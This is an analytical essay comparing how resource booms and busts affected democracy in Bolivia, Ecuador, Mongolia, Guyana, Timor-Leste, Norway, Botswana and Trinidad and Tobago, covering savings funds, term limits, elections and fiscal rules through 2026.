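Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, was a conservative who owed his popularity mainly to his campaign against guerrillas. He had already won a second term through a constitutional amendment. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court voted seven to two against a referendum on allowing a third, and he accepted the ruling. Seven years later, Bolivia's tribunal, whose judges came from a list drawn up by the president's party, ruled that the president could run again.

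Peru's parties were also discredited, but its state did not own the resource rent. Mazzuca thought in 2012 that nationalizing the mines would be an easy way to get the same kind of government in Peru, but that the country would lose its reputation with investors. No president tried it, and since 2018 Congress has repeatedly forced presidents out.

Americas Quarterly's *Resource Nationalism* points out that governments on both wings of the left, including moderate ones, raised taxes on resource companies and enlarged their state companies. Taking a larger share of resource rents was therefore more common than concentrating power.

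Private ownership of a resource can restrain a government, as it did in Argentina, where the windfall came from soy grown on private land. When President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner tried to raise export taxes in 2008, farmers' resistance forced her to send the plan to Congress, which narrowly rejected it.

Chile and Peru suggest that a president needed both weak parties and state control of the rent to concentrate power, but the evidence for each condition comes from only one country. El Salvador, which has no oil, shows that the money is not necessary. Its old parties had lost voters' trust when Nayib Bukele took office in 2019, and his majority replaced the constitutional judges in 2021 and abolished term limits in 2025. Liddiard, in *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?*, argues more generally that populists in office wear down checks on the executive, and includes Turkey, a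 large oil importer, among the wealthiest democracies to have broken down. The boom is thus a more convincing explanation of why Correa and Morales kept winning than of why they could rewrite the rules.

### After prices fell

Mazzuca predicted that rentier populism would be very fragile if prices dropped, because a government short of money must either fall or make concessions to taxpayers and lenders. Events in Ecuador closely matched this prediction. Correa did not run in 2017, and his chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, won narrowly, broke with him and made peace with business and the press. In a February 2018 referendum, 64 per cent of voters chose to restore term limits. The referendum also created a temporary council that dismissed the whole Constitutional Court, so Moreno used methods much like Correa's to undo Correa's control of the judges.

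Falling gas prices took much longer to weaken the ruling party in Bolivia. Morales lost the 2016 referendum after prices had fallen, but a scandal over a former partner's job at a company with state contracts also hurt him, and the economy was still growing by more than 4 per cent a year as the government spent its savings. Foreign reserves fell from about 15 billion dollars in 2014 to under 2 billion in 2023, and gas exports shrank. MAS returned to power under Luis Arce in 2020 with 55 per cent of the vote. In 2025, when dollars and fuel were scarce, its candidate got about 3 per cent, and Rodrigo Paz, a centrist senator, won the presidency. Morales could not stand because the tribunal had reversed its 2017 ruling in December 2023. By then he and Arce were rivals, so the reversal is weak evidence of judicial independence.

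Checks on power are still weak in both countries, according to V-Dem's scores. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for a constituent assembly. In July 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a request to lift the suspension of Correa's party, as El Siglo's *Corte Constitucional de Ecuador rechaza demanda del correísmo para levantar su suspensión* (2026) reported. Days later, the electoral tribunal also suspended the party that Correa's movement had planned to run with, according to Europa Press' *Autoridades electorales de Ecuador suspenden al partido correísta* (2026). The movement was still disqualified on the eve of local elections in late November, according to Correo's *Las elecciones locales en Ecuador enfrentan a Noboa con el correísmo* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Equador vive crise eleitoral sob Noboa com partidos suspensos* (2026) notes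 that the country's institutions began to be politicized before Noboa. The politicians who weakened those institutions during the boom are now among those harmed by their weakness.

Paz has had little money and faced much unrest. In June 2026, after more than 50 days of protests and roadblocks, he declared a state of exception, a form of emergency rule. At least 22 people died in the unrest, according to *Crisis en Bolivia* (Quispe, 2026). In September he boasted that more than 87 per cent of parliament would support changes to the constitution, according to El Día's *Paz destaca respaldo del 87% en la Asamblea* (2026). CNN Chile's *Gobierno de Bolivia acusa al expresidente Evo Morales* (2026) reported that in November the government accused Morales of leading a drug cartel, while he stayed in his political stronghold to avoid arrest.

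That support has limits. On 1 December the parties in the legislature agreed not to extend the emergency beyond mid-December, although the defence minister wanted to continue it (Erbol, *Lara y bancadas acuerdan no apoyar ampliación del estado de excepción*, 2026). The parties want to change the constitution to attract investors, with clearer rules on arbitration and more independent courts. Mazzuca had expected that when a government's rents run out, the people it must turn to would make such demands.

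## How have young democracies such as Mongolia and Guyana handled resource booms?

Mongolia had held competitive elections for about 15 years when its mining boom began, and Guyana had held them for 23 years when ExxonMobil found oil offshore in 2015. Timor-Leste started earning oil money almost as soon as it became independent in 2002. All three still choose their governments in elections, and none of their leaders has rewritten the constitution to stay in office, as Correa and Morales tried to do. But checks on the executive have weakened in Mongolia and Guyana, and Guyana's government refused for five months to give up power after losing the 2020 election.

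### Mongolia's copper and coal

Protests in early 1990 ended one-party communist rule in Mongolia. The country held its first multi-party elections that July and adopted a democratic constitution in January 1992. The former communists, now called the Mongolian People's Party (MPP), lost the 1996 parliamentary election and gave up power peacefully.

Mongolia exported copper from a mine it had built with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. After about 2005, Chinese demand pushed up the copper price and created a large market for Mongolian coal. In 2006 parliament passed a windfall tax of 68 per cent on the part of the copper price above 2,600 dollars a tonne. At that year's average price of roughly 6,700 dollars, the tax came to almost 2,800 dollars a tonne. Foreign investors would not develop Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit in the Gobi desert, under the tax, and parliament voted in 2009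 to repeal it.

Under an agreement of October 2009, the state owns 34 per cent of the Oyu Tolgoi mine and foreign investors, now Rio Tinto alone, own 66 per cent. The state could not pay its share of the construction costs, so the investors lent it the money, to be repaid with interest from its future dividends. The mine has paid taxes and royalties since it opened in 2013, but rising costs increased the state's debt, and the mine paid no dividends. In January 2022 Rio Tinto wrote off 2.4 billion dollars of the debt to settle a dispute over the underground part of the mine. The finance minister said in September 2026 that dividends would start in 2027 instead of 2037, according to Sonin.mn's *З.Мэндсайхан* (2026). The draft budget for 2027 includes three trillion tögrög in expected dividends, roughly 850 million dollars.

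Minerals make up about nine tenths of Mongolia's exports but a smaller share of government revenue, which can be estimated from figures in the IMF's *Mongolia 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). In 2024 the government had a surplus, before interest payments, of 2.8 per cent of GDP. Without mining it would have had a deficit of 8.9 per cent. The difference of 11.7 points is about 30 per cent of that year's total revenue, and the same calculation gives 25 per cent for 2022. Mongolia is therefore less dependent on minerals than Venezuela was on oil in the 1970s, but still exposed to price falls. Coal prices fell by 38 per cent in 2025, and total revenue fell from 39.2 to 35.3 per cent of GDP, according to Emerging Europe's *Going overground*.

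### Handouts, stolen coal and tax cuts

In Mongolia's 2008 election campaign, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tögrög from mining income. The MPP answered with 1.5 million, about 1,300 dollars. Paying that to 2.7 million people would have cost about 4 trillion tögrög, nearly twice the government's yearly revenue. The MPP won, the Democrats alleged fraud, and five people died in the riots that followed. The two parties then formed a coalition, which paid citizens much smaller monthly sums from 2010, partly with money borrowed against future coal sales.

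Most citizens also received 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi (ETT), the state company that owns the country's largest coal deposit. Before the 2016 election, a government led by the Democratic Party offered to buy some of these shares back for cash, but the party won only 9 of the 76 seats. The MPP had also lost in 2012, after two years of handouts. Windfalls helped Brazilian mayors win re-election but did not reliably help Mongolian governments, perhaps because both parties could promise the same money.

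In December 2022 thousands of people protested in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, over reports that officials and business people had stolen coal bound for China. Some estimates of the loss ran to billions of dollars, though they rested partly on gaps between Mongolian and Chinese trade records. The government published the contracts of ETT, the state-owned coal company, and started to sell coal through the stock exchange. The protests are hard to explain if people don't care how leaders use money that did not come from their taxes. They fit better with experiments in Uganda and Ghana, where people punished leaders for misusing funds that they felt were theirs, since most of the Mongolian protesters owned shares in ETT.

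In April 2024, Mongolia's parliament passed a sovereign wealth fund law that divides mining income among long-term savings, accounts that citizens can use for housing, health care and education, and a fund for development projects. Pressure to spend has continued. Government spending rose by 67 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and in an August 2026 assessment, the IMF (2026) still asked for stronger governance of the mining funds.

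The IMF also urged the government to reconsider a package of cuts to taxes outside mining. Prime Minister Uchral Nyam-Osor instead defended tax cuts at a public meeting in November, according to the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ's *Н.Учрал* (2026). He promised 1.3 trillion tögrög of tax relief in 2027. State companies would pay 3.5 trillion of their profits into the budget to fund the tax reform and higher pensions, among other things. That is 0.37 tögrög of relief for each tögrög of profit, a little more than the average offset in the cross-country studies, although some of the profits would probably have reached the budget anyway. The relief would also come near elections, like the weaker tax enforcement that McGuirk found in Africa. Mongolia is due to elect a president in 2027 and a parliament in 2028, and in *Mongolia* (2026) the IMF expects these elections to make bad fiscal decisions more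 likely.

### Three prime ministers and a resignation

Thousands of young Mongolians protested in 2025 against corruption and wealthy elites, as The New Nation reported, and Prime Minister Oyun-Erdene Luvsannamsrai lost a confidence vote in early June. His successor, Zandanshatar Gombojav, wanted to base mining royalties on domestic exchange prices instead of international ones. Critics warned that this would reduce budget revenue, according to The Sun Malaysia, and in October parliament voted to dismiss him.

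President Khurelsukh Ukhnaa vetoed the dismissal of Mongolia's prime minister. His office objected because too few members were present when parliament took up the matter, Kohn (2025) reports in *Mongolia's PM to stay in power after court rules dismissal illegal*. Two days later the nine-member Constitutional Court also ruled the dismissal illegal.

Zandanshatar resigned anyway in March 2026, after an opposition boycott and quarrels inside the MPP had left parliament unable to vote. His successor, Uchral, was the third prime minister in nine months and, according to Newsday, a compromise between the MPP's factions. In November President Khurelsukh resigned too, after a rival from his own party accused him of profiting from a railway project, which he denied. Parliament accepted the resignation with 96 of 104 votes, and the country must elect a new president within four months, according to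 ABC News' *Mongolia's lawmakers accept president's resignation following corruption accusations* (2026).

Dierkes (2026), in *Khurelsukh Resigns as President*, doubts that corruption accusations were the real reason Khurelsukh resigned, because earlier presidents had faced similar ones and stayed in office. Khurelsukh had also resigned as prime minister in January 2021, citing protests, and won the presidency months later. A resignation over corruption may therefore owe more to a politician's plans than to accountability.

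### Why has Mongolia's democracy lasted?

Democracy indexes differ on how well Mongolia's democracy has lasted. Polity gave Mongolia the top score of +10 until its data stopped in 2018. Mongolia's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index was around 0.5 for much of the boom but had fallen to 0.42 by the end of 2025.

One explanation for the durability of Mongolia's democracy is that its constitution divides power. The prime minister needs parliament's support, while voters separately elect a president who can veto laws. Parliament, the president and the Supreme Court each nominate three of the Constitutional Court's judges. In 2021 this court stopped President Battulga Khaltmaa from seeking a second term, whereas Bolivia's tribunal had let Morales run for a fourth.

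The October 2025 veto is weaker evidence, because Khurelsukh was protecting his own former chief of staff. Divided power also failed to protect judges and prosecutors in March 2019, when an MPP parliament and a Democratic Party president agreed on a law that made them easier to remove. The chief justice and the prosecutor general soon lost their posts.

Alternation between parties better explains why Mongolia's democratic rules held during the first part of the boom. Voters replaced the government in 2012 and again in 2016, so each party could expect to return to office and had a reason to leave the rules alone. But the Mongolian People's Party (MPP) has won every parliamentary election since 2016, and V-Dem's democracy score for the country has fallen during that time. Most of the recent struggles over power have taken place inside the MPP. Its factions still prevent any one leader from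 controlling the mining money for long, but they protect democracy less reliably than an opposition that can win elections.

Protest has brought down a prime minister and exposed the coal contracts, but it has not changed who controls ETT. Protest also depends on the government tolerating it.

Mongolia's location between Russia and China could either hurt or help its democracy. Herb found that a region's democracy scores predict a country's own, which would suggest an undemocratic Mongolia. Some scholars argue that the danger from these neighbours helps, because being a democracy wins Mongolia support from the United States, Japan and Europe. This is hard to test because Mongolia's neighbours have been the same throughout, and for the same reason its location cannot explain why its democracy score has declined.

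### Guyana and the election of 2020

Guyana became independent from Britain in 1966 and was a dictatorship from 1968 until it held free elections in 1992. Most Indo-Guyanese, about 40 per cent of the population, support the People's Progressive Party (PPP). Most Afro-Guyanese, about 30 per cent, support the People's National Congress (PNC), the party of the former dictatorship. Oil production began in December 2019. According to Swenson and Schmoll, oil now supplies more than 37 per cent of government revenue and 92 per cent of exports, and the budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Since the budget grew this much and oil supplies little more than a third of revenue, ordinary taxes and borrowing must also have grown considerably, so oil has added to taxes more than it has replaced them.

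Guyana's political crisis came before most of its oil money. In December 2018 the PNC-led government lost a confidence vote by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it until March 2020. The PPP won narrowly, and officials then altered the count in the largest district to make the PNC's David Granger the winner. Granger conceded after five months, by which time the Caribbean Court of Justice had ruled against his side and the United States had imposed travel bans on some of those responsible.

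Swenson and Schmoll blame the electoral system and the parties. Guyana elects its parliament proportionally, but the party list with the most votes takes the presidency. If three lists win 45, 40 and 15 per cent, the largest gets the whole executive, along with the security forces and public media, and does not have to bargain with anyone. Where people mostly vote by ethnicity, the losers may expect to stay out of power for a long time.

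Guyana's history supports this explanation. The PNC refused to accept its defeats in 1997 and 2001, and in 2014, months before the oil discovery, a PPP president suspended parliament to avoid losing a confidence vote. A former auditor general told Swenson and Schmoll that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same".

### Can the harm begin at discovery?

Some researchers argue that a resource curse can start before any money arrives, and they call this the "presource curse". A discovery raises expectations, so governments borrow, voters demand more and politicians fight over future income. In Caselli and Tesei's threshold model, resource rents can make an incumbent willing to pay to keep power, and expected rents could have the same effect. President David Granger's government knew that whoever won the 2020 election would receive Guyana's first large oil payments.

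The two most recent defeats of a Guyanese government give this idea some support. In May 2015, just before ExxonMobil announced its oil discovery, the PPP lost power by one seat and left office within days. The PNC lost almost as narrowly in 2020 but stayed in office for five months. But these were different parties, and the PNC had the worse record long before anyone found oil. Most of Swenson and Schmoll's interviewees thought that oil might have added to the incentive to stay but was not the root of the problem. That seems fair, though oil may still have prolonged the crisis.

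Swenson and Schmoll also looked for the usual mechanisms of the resource curse and found little sign of them. Police spending grew more slowly than the budget, and public jobs rose only from 22 per cent of employment in late 2017 to 23 per cent in early 2021. The jobs figures end a little over a year after production began, so they don't cover the years when most of the money arrived.

Evidence from those years is more worrying. Granger's government had created a Natural Resource Fund in 2019 with strict spending limits. The PPP loosened the rules in 2021 and gave the fund a government-appointed board, and in 2024 it sharply raised the withdrawal limits. That year it also announced free university tuition, cheaper electricity and a one-off cash grant of 1,000 dollars. In September 2025 the PPP won a larger majority in an election that EU observers called competitive but marked by an "undue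 advantage of incumbency". This result is what the studies of Brazilian mayors would predict, although voters may also have rewarded the government for real benefits.

Swenson and Schmoll also see a danger in spending too little. A new party led by Azruddin Mohamed, a businessman under US sanctions for alleged bribery and tax evasion, came second in the 2025 election. It had promised ordinary people more of the oil money and drawn on anger at the contract with ExxonMobil's consortium, which had left the government only 14.5 per cent of project revenue up to 2021. That election was calmer than the one in 2020, but the governing party won it, so nobody yet knows whether a Guyanese government will give up full control of the oil money after losing.

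### Timor-Leste's very large oil income

Timor-Leste has depended on oil far more than Mongolia or Guyana. Oil income has averaged about 40 per cent of GDP since 2001, and withdrawals from its petroleum fund paid for about 85 per cent of state spending between 2008 and 2022. Its citizens pay little tax, and its government is closer to fiscal independence from them than the government of any other democracy discussed so far. Yet power has passed peacefully between rival parties after elections in 2007, 2017, 2018 and 2023.

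Good management of the money is not the reason. The law limits withdrawals to a sustainable level, about 3 per cent of the country's petroleum wealth a year, but parliament can approve more, and governments withdrew more than that in every year but one from 2009 to 2022. Cash payments to veterans of the independence struggle have cost more than the health budget. The government did follow the rules in 2005 and 2006, when the country came close to civil war.

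Swenson and Schmoll credit the independence movement, whose structure encouraged inclusive institutions, as well as support from abroad and popular leaders committed to democracy. No party could write the 2002 constitution alone, so the parties agreed on proportional elections, a prime minister who answers to parliament and a fairly weak president. The leaders' commitment is harder to use as an explanation, because the best evidence for it is that they accepted defeat, which is the outcome it is meant to explain.

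| | Resource money | What the winner of an election gets | Governing parties that lost power in elections since the boom began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | About 30% of revenue (2024) | A parliamentary majority, with a separately elected president | 2012, 2016 |
| Guyana | Over 37% of revenue | The whole executive, even without a majority | 2020, after five months of refusal |
| Timor-Leste | About 85% of spending (2008–2022) | Usually a share in a coalition | 2007, 2017, 2018, 2023 |

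Of the three countries, the most oil-dependent has had the most changes of government, and the worst crisis occurred in the one with a winner-take-all system. The amount of resource money clearly does not explain the differences between them, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of electoral rules from that of ethnic division.

Citizens of Timor-Leste also monitor public money that did not come from their taxes. In September 2025, students protested against a plan to buy new cars for members of parliament, and parliament dropped it. The country's main oil and gas field stopped producing that year, and officials forecast that the petroleum fund will run out in the 2030s. Timor-Leste's democracy has survived the boom but has not yet had to cope with a collapse in resource revenue, as Venezuela's did.

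## Why did democracy last in Norway, Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago?

Norway, Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago have each had at least one collapse in resource income, and all three still choose their governments in competitive elections. The usual explanation is that they had good institutions before the resource money came. That fits Norway better than the other two, whose democracies looked no stronger than Venezuela's in the early 1970s and which have since managed their money much less carefully than Norway has.

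### What Norway had before the oil

Norway has had a constitution since 1814, governments that answer to parliament since 1884, and votes for women since 1913. When Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in late 1969, the country already had a professional civil service, a varied economy and a tax system that reached almost everyone. It introduced VAT in January 1970, weeks after the discovery. Karl contrasts Norway with Venezuela because Norwegian politicians fitted oil income into an existing state, while Venezuela had built its state on payments from oil companies.

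Norway still made some of the usual mistakes. In the mid-1970s its government borrowed heavily abroad against future oil income and subsidized failing industries, and in 1978 it had to freeze wages and prices. When the oil price halved in 1986, Prime Minister Kåre Willoch asked parliament to raise the petrol tax, lost the vote and resigned. The Labour government that followed devalued the krone and tightened the budget, while Venezuela's government responded to the same price fall by borrowing.

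Parliament also restrained the state oil company. By the early 1980s Statoil, founded in 1972, was on course to control more money than many ministries. The main parties agreed that from 1985 most of its income from the fields would go directly to the state.

### How Norway taxes, saves and spends

Oil companies in Norway pay 78 per cent tax on an extra krone of profit. *The petroleum tax system*, on the official website Norwegian Petroleum, sets out the calculation. On a profit of 100, a company pays ordinary company tax of 22, then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on the remaining 78, which comes to 56. Companies can deduct investments from the special tax immediately, and if they make a loss, the state refunds its special-tax value the following year. The state therefore bears much of the cost of a dry well, which is why companies keep drilling despite the high tax rate.

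The website estimates that companies will pay about 386 billion kroner in 2026. The budget proposal for that year had expected about 303 billion, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Ministers cannot simply spend the extra 83 billion. Norway's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* puts the state's net petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, and only a resolution of the Storting, Norway's parliament, can move money from the fund to the budget. The government may not borrow to pay for its budget while the fund has money in it, and the fund must invest abroad.

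Since 2001 a spending rule has guided how much the Storting withdraws from Norway's oil fund. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation, according to the Norwegian government's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. The first government to use the rule put that return at 4 per cent. A commission led by the economist Øystein Thøgersen later recommended slower spending, and the government cut the figure to 3 per cent in 2017, according to the Norwegian School of Economics' *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*. If a price rise brings in an extra 100 billion kroner, the government saves all of it and can then spend about 3 billion more every year.

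Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each resident and ten times what the central government spends in a year. In its 2026 budget, the government proposed taking 579 billion kroner from the fund, 2.8 per cent of its value, to pay for 26.8 per cent of government spending outside the petroleum sector. For 2027 it wants 608 billion, or 2.7 per cent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

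Taxes on the rest of the economy cover most of the remainder. They come to 1,560 billion kroner in the 2026 budget proposal, or 72 per cent of spending outside the petroleum sector. A change in payment dates inflates that figure, but the share was still 69 per cent in 2025.

If the Storting abolished these taxes and paid for everything from the fund, the money would last about ten years, even if the fund earned nothing. No other democracy in these case studies has had such a choice. Norway's government still depends on its taxpayers because parliament keeps deciding that it should. An ordinary majority could reverse that decision, because the spending rule is only a guideline.

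Coalition politics helps to explain why parliament has limited its spending of oil money. The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025) reported that five parties had to agree before the 2026 budget could pass, and that the smaller ones won cheaper public transport among other things. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* puts the adopted budget's withdrawal from the oil fund at 584 billion kroner, less than 1 per cent more than the government had proposed. Voters have not always welcomed this restraint. The political scientist Ola Listhaug found in 2005 that Norwegians who wanted to use more of the oil money trusted politicians less.

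The rule hasn't insulated the country from oil, either. Research described by the Economic Research Forum found that public spending in Norway still rose with the oil price, because a higher price made the fund larger, and the government could spend a fixed percentage of it. Withdrawals rose from 10.2 per cent of mainland GDP in 2024 to 13.1 per cent in the 2026 proposal. Norway also depends more on financial markets now. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost 670 billion kroner, more than the government takes out in a year.

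### Botswana's bargain over diamonds

Botswana held its first general election in 1965 and became independent from Britain in 1966, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world. De Beers, the South African diamond company, found the Orapa deposit in 1967. In 1969 it set up a joint company, Debswana, with the government (Keaketswe 2026, *Botswana*). The government began with 15 per cent of the company and raised its share to half by 1975. Including taxes and royalties, the government has received roughly four fifths of the profits.

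Botswana's first step was a 1967 law that gave mineral rights to the state instead of the tribes. The country's first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to the chieftaincy of the people on whose land the Orapa diamond mine lay, so his own group gave up the most. In 2003 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that the law avoided a fight over the diamonds. They traced Botswana's success to older limits on chiefs, light colonial rule, and leaders who owned cattle and wanted secure property rights.

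Diamonds have historically supplied at least 70 per cent of Botswana's exports, a third of government revenue and a quarter of GDP, according to the journalist Peter Fabricius in allAfrica's *Botswana’s Boko Doubles Down on Diamond Industry* (2026). A customs union with South Africa and other neighbours has often supplied another quarter of government revenue, so citizens' taxes have funded a smaller share of the state than in Norway.

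Botswana's central bank has invested part of the country's savings abroad through the Pula Fund since 1994. Under a budget guideline, the government was supposed to pay its running costs, apart from health and education, from non-mineral income. The Pula Fund never had a withdrawal limit like Norway's, and ministers could choose whether to follow the guideline. They mostly followed it until the 2008 financial crisis.

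### Did diamonds keep one party in power for 58 years?

The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) governed from independence until 2024. Diamond money gave the party advantages. The government could pay for schools, clinics and drought relief, the state became the country's largest employer, and opposition parties had no public funding. But the party's election results did not closely follow diamond wealth.

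| Election | BDP share of the vote | BDP seats | Diamond income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 80% | 28 of 31 | None |
| 1969 | 68% | 24 of 31 | None |
| 1989 | 65% | 31 of 34 | High |
| 2009 | 53% | 45 of 57 | Sharp fall |
| 2014 | 47% | 37 of 57 | Recovered |
| 2019 | 53% | 38 of 57 | Weakening |
| 2024 | 31% | 4 of 61 | Sharp fall |

The BDP was dominant before the first mine opened in 1971, and it lost votes during the decades in which diamond income was highest, as people moved to towns where the opposition was stronger. At most, diamonds slowed that decline. The electoral system also helped the party keep its majority. Each constituency elects one member, and rival opposition parties split the vote, so in 2014 the BDP won almost two thirds of the seats with less than half of the votes.

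Accountability was imperfect during the Botswana Democratic Party's long rule. A land inquiry forced the vice-president to resign in 1992, and the anti-corruption agency created two years later answered to the president's office. The state also removed San people from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, until the High Court ruled against it in 2006. Parliament rather than voters chooses the president, and since 1998 the vice-president has automatically taken over when a president leaves early. Three presidents in a row left early, which gave their successors the advantage of already being in office. But Botswana also adopted a ten-year limit on presidents in the late 1990s, and both presidents who have reached it stepped down. Chávez, Correa and Morales, by contrast, all got their own term limits removed.

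### The slump and the defeat of 2024

Global demand for natural diamonds began falling in 2023 as cheaper laboratory-grown stones spread and Chinese buyers bought less. Debswana's sales nearly halved in the first half of 2024, and Botswana's economy shrank by 2.8 per cent that year. In October the Umbrella for Democratic Change, led by Duma Boko, won 36 of the 61 elected seats in parliament. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had finished counting.

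The diamond slump probably made the BDP's 2024 defeat much larger, but it can't be the only cause. The economy shrank by more than 7 per cent in 2009 as diamond sales collapsed, yet the BDP won easily that October. The government had large savings and could borrow cheaply, and the diamond market recovered within a year. By 2024 the government had much less to spend. The BDP had also split, with the former president Ian Khama campaigning against his own successor. Anger had been growing for years over corruption and unemployment, which exceeded a quarter of the workforce.

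Botswana's voters held the ruling party accountable by voting it out when the money ran short, and the party left office. But a government may be most willing to leave when there is little money left to control, and whether a ruling party in Botswana would give up power during a boom remains untested.

### Boko's government up to late 2026

Boko inherited the slump, and the economy shrank by another 0.7 per cent in 2025. That August he declared a public health emergency because hospitals had run short of medicines. By November 2026 the government had used up its savings and its debt was approaching the country's ceiling of 40 per cent of GDP, according to The Patriot on Sunday's *Turning the Private Sector into a real engine of growth* (2026).

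His main response has been to buy more of the diamond industry. The mining group Anglo American is selling its controlling stake in De Beers. Boko first wanted a majority for Botswana, but by June he had given that up, and his government had replaced three members of the body that oversees mining policy (Africa Intelligence's *Duma Boko reshapes De Beers strategy and renews mining leadership* (2026)). On 9 November he announced that the country would double its stake from 15 to 30 per cent, alongside a consortium of buyers (The Rio Times' *Botswana to Double Its De Beers Stake to 30%* (2026)).

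Botswana's decision to raise its stake in De Beers alarmed most observers, according to Fabricius. Stoddard (2026) accused the government of idealizing its past. The opposition leader, Dumelang Saleshando, told parliament that buying more of De Beers was not the same as owning more of the country's future (Monnaatlala, 2026). Norway's fund must invest abroad so that the country's savings don't fall along with its oil industry, whereas Botswana is investing more in diamonds just after the industry failed it. If diamond prices recover, though, the state will receive a larger share of the gain.

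In late November Boko told his cabinet's economic committee that he wanted delivery and "no unnecessary debates, discussions", according to allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026). Two years after his election, his government has little to show on the economy, little money with which to entrench itself, and an opposition that could plausibly replace it.

### Trinidad and Tobago's unrest and its oil boom

The People's National Movement (PNM), led by Eric Williams, won Trinidad and Tobago's 1956 election and governed for 30 years. Its hold on power looked fragile in 1970, when months of Black Power marches against unemployment and foreign-owned business ended in a state of emergency and a mutiny by part of the army. The opposition boycotted the 1971 election, in which a third of voters took part and the PNM won all 36 seats.

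Then the oil price quadrupled. Williams had announced in 1973 that he would retire, but he changed his mind. His government bought out foreign companies, built a gas-based industrial estate, subsidized food and fuel, and expanded a public works programme that gave the urban poor short-term jobs. Dunning's argument that rents can stabilize a democracy under strain fits these years well. The complaint that rents entrench incumbents also fits, since the PNM stayed in office until 1986 and its governments faced a series of corruption scandals over public contracts.

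In December 1986, after oil prices had halved, an alliance of parties won 33 of the 36 seats in Trinidad and Tobago's parliament, and the ruling PNM handed over power. Like Venezuela's government in 1989, the new government had to impose austerity. It cut public wages and introduced VAT in January 1990. That July an armed group, the Jamaat al Muslimeen, stormed parliament and held the prime minister, A. N. R. Robinson, hostage for six days. About two dozen people died. The army stayed loyal and the gunmen surrendered. In 1991 voters voted the government out and returned the PNM to power under a new leader.

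Power changed hands again in 1995, 2001, 2010, 2015 and 2025. In 2001 the two main parties won 18 seats each, and Robinson, by then the country's president, chose the prime minister. The governing party reluctantly accepted his choice. In April 2025 Kamla Persad-Bissessar's United National Congress won 26 of 41 seats and defeated the PNM government of Stuart Young, who had been prime minister for six weeks.

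Changes of government have not ended corruption or patronage in Trinidad and Tobago. In 2023 a Florida jury found a former finance minister and a businessman liable for fraud over contracts for the country's main airport, built in the 1990s. Public works jobs still tend to go to supporters of the party in power, and within months of the 2025 election the new government had ended contracts that employed more than 10,000 people. A party's supporters can lose their income when it loses an election, but the losing party has left office each time.

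### Why Trinidad's savings fund has not saved much

Energy supplied nearly 20 per cent of Trinidad and Tobago's GDP, about 80 per cent of its goods exports and roughly 35 per cent of central government revenue in 2025, according to the IMF staff paper *Trinidad and Tobago Selected Issues* (Chaverri Morales, Nagle and Matz, 2026). The 2027 budget projects only 14.4 billion of 59.7 billion Trinidad and Tobago dollars in revenue from oil, or 24 per cent (Trinidad Guardian, *Government projects $63.4B Budget for 2027*, 2026). The IMF staff probably define energy revenue more broadly.

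Trinidad and Tobago's Heritage and Stabilisation Fund, set up in 2007, works differently from Norway's. The government must deposit money when quarterly petroleum revenue is more than 10 per cent above the budget forecast. It may withdraw money when a year's revenue is at least 10 per cent below the forecast. The most it can withdraw is 60 per cent of the shortfall or 25 per cent of the fund, whichever is less.

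Both conditions depend on the government's own forecast. If petroleum revenue is 12 billion and the finance minister had forecast 14 billion, the government may withdraw up to 1.2 billion from the fund. If the forecast had been 10.5 billion, it must deposit 1.5 billion. The fund therefore grows when revenue exceeds the forecast, and a government that correctly forecasts a long boom can spend all the revenue from it. In Norway the forecast makes no difference, because all petroleum income goes into the fund first.

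Trinidad and Tobago's government debt rose from 27 per cent of GDP in 2005 to about 68 per cent at the end of 2025, while its sovereign wealth fund holds assets worth about 24 per cent of GDP. Chaverri Morales and colleagues found that government spending moved almost exactly with the oil price between 1990 and 2008. After 2008, revenue fell but spending did not.

They also calculated how large a deficit, before energy income and interest payments, Trinidad and Tobago's oil and gas wealth could support. The limit is 3.7 per cent of non-energy GDP for the wealth to last indefinitely, or 9 per cent if the country uses it up in ten years. They forecast a deficit of 14.3 per cent for 2026. Norway's comparable deficit is nearly as large, at 13.1 per cent of mainland GDP, but the return on its savings can pay for it.

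Trinidad and Tobago's governments made five withdrawals from the country's Heritage and Stabilisation Fund between December 2023 and December 2025, according to First Citizens' *The Heritage and Stabilisation Fund*. Investment gains hid the effect of these withdrawals. The fund still held 6.38 billion US dollars in February 2026, according to Caribbean Today's *IMF Says Trinidad and Tobago’s Economy is Gradually Recovering*. Higher energy prices brought the government a new windfall in the third quarter of 2026, and a Trinidad Guardian article, *Will Mr Tancoo hide T&T’s energy windfall?* (2026), asked what the finance minister, Davendranath Tancoo, would do with it. His budget proposed a fiscal responsibility law, but few people examined the plan, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Getting to fiscal responsibility* (2026).

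### What do the three countries have in common?

| | Norway | Botswana | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government by elected leaders before the rents | Generations | Six years | 17 years before the 1973 surge |
| Resources as a share of government revenue | 25% (2026 proposal) | About a third, historically | About 35% (2025) |
| Ordinary taxes | Heavy | Light | Moderate |
| Saving rule | Spend about 3% of the fund a year | Guideline, no withdrawal limit | Depends on the budget forecast |
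| Savings and debt | Fund worth ten years of spending | Savings used up, debt near 40% of GDP | Fund 24% of GDP, debt 68% |
| Changes between rival parties in government since the rents came or surged | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Population | 5.6 million | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

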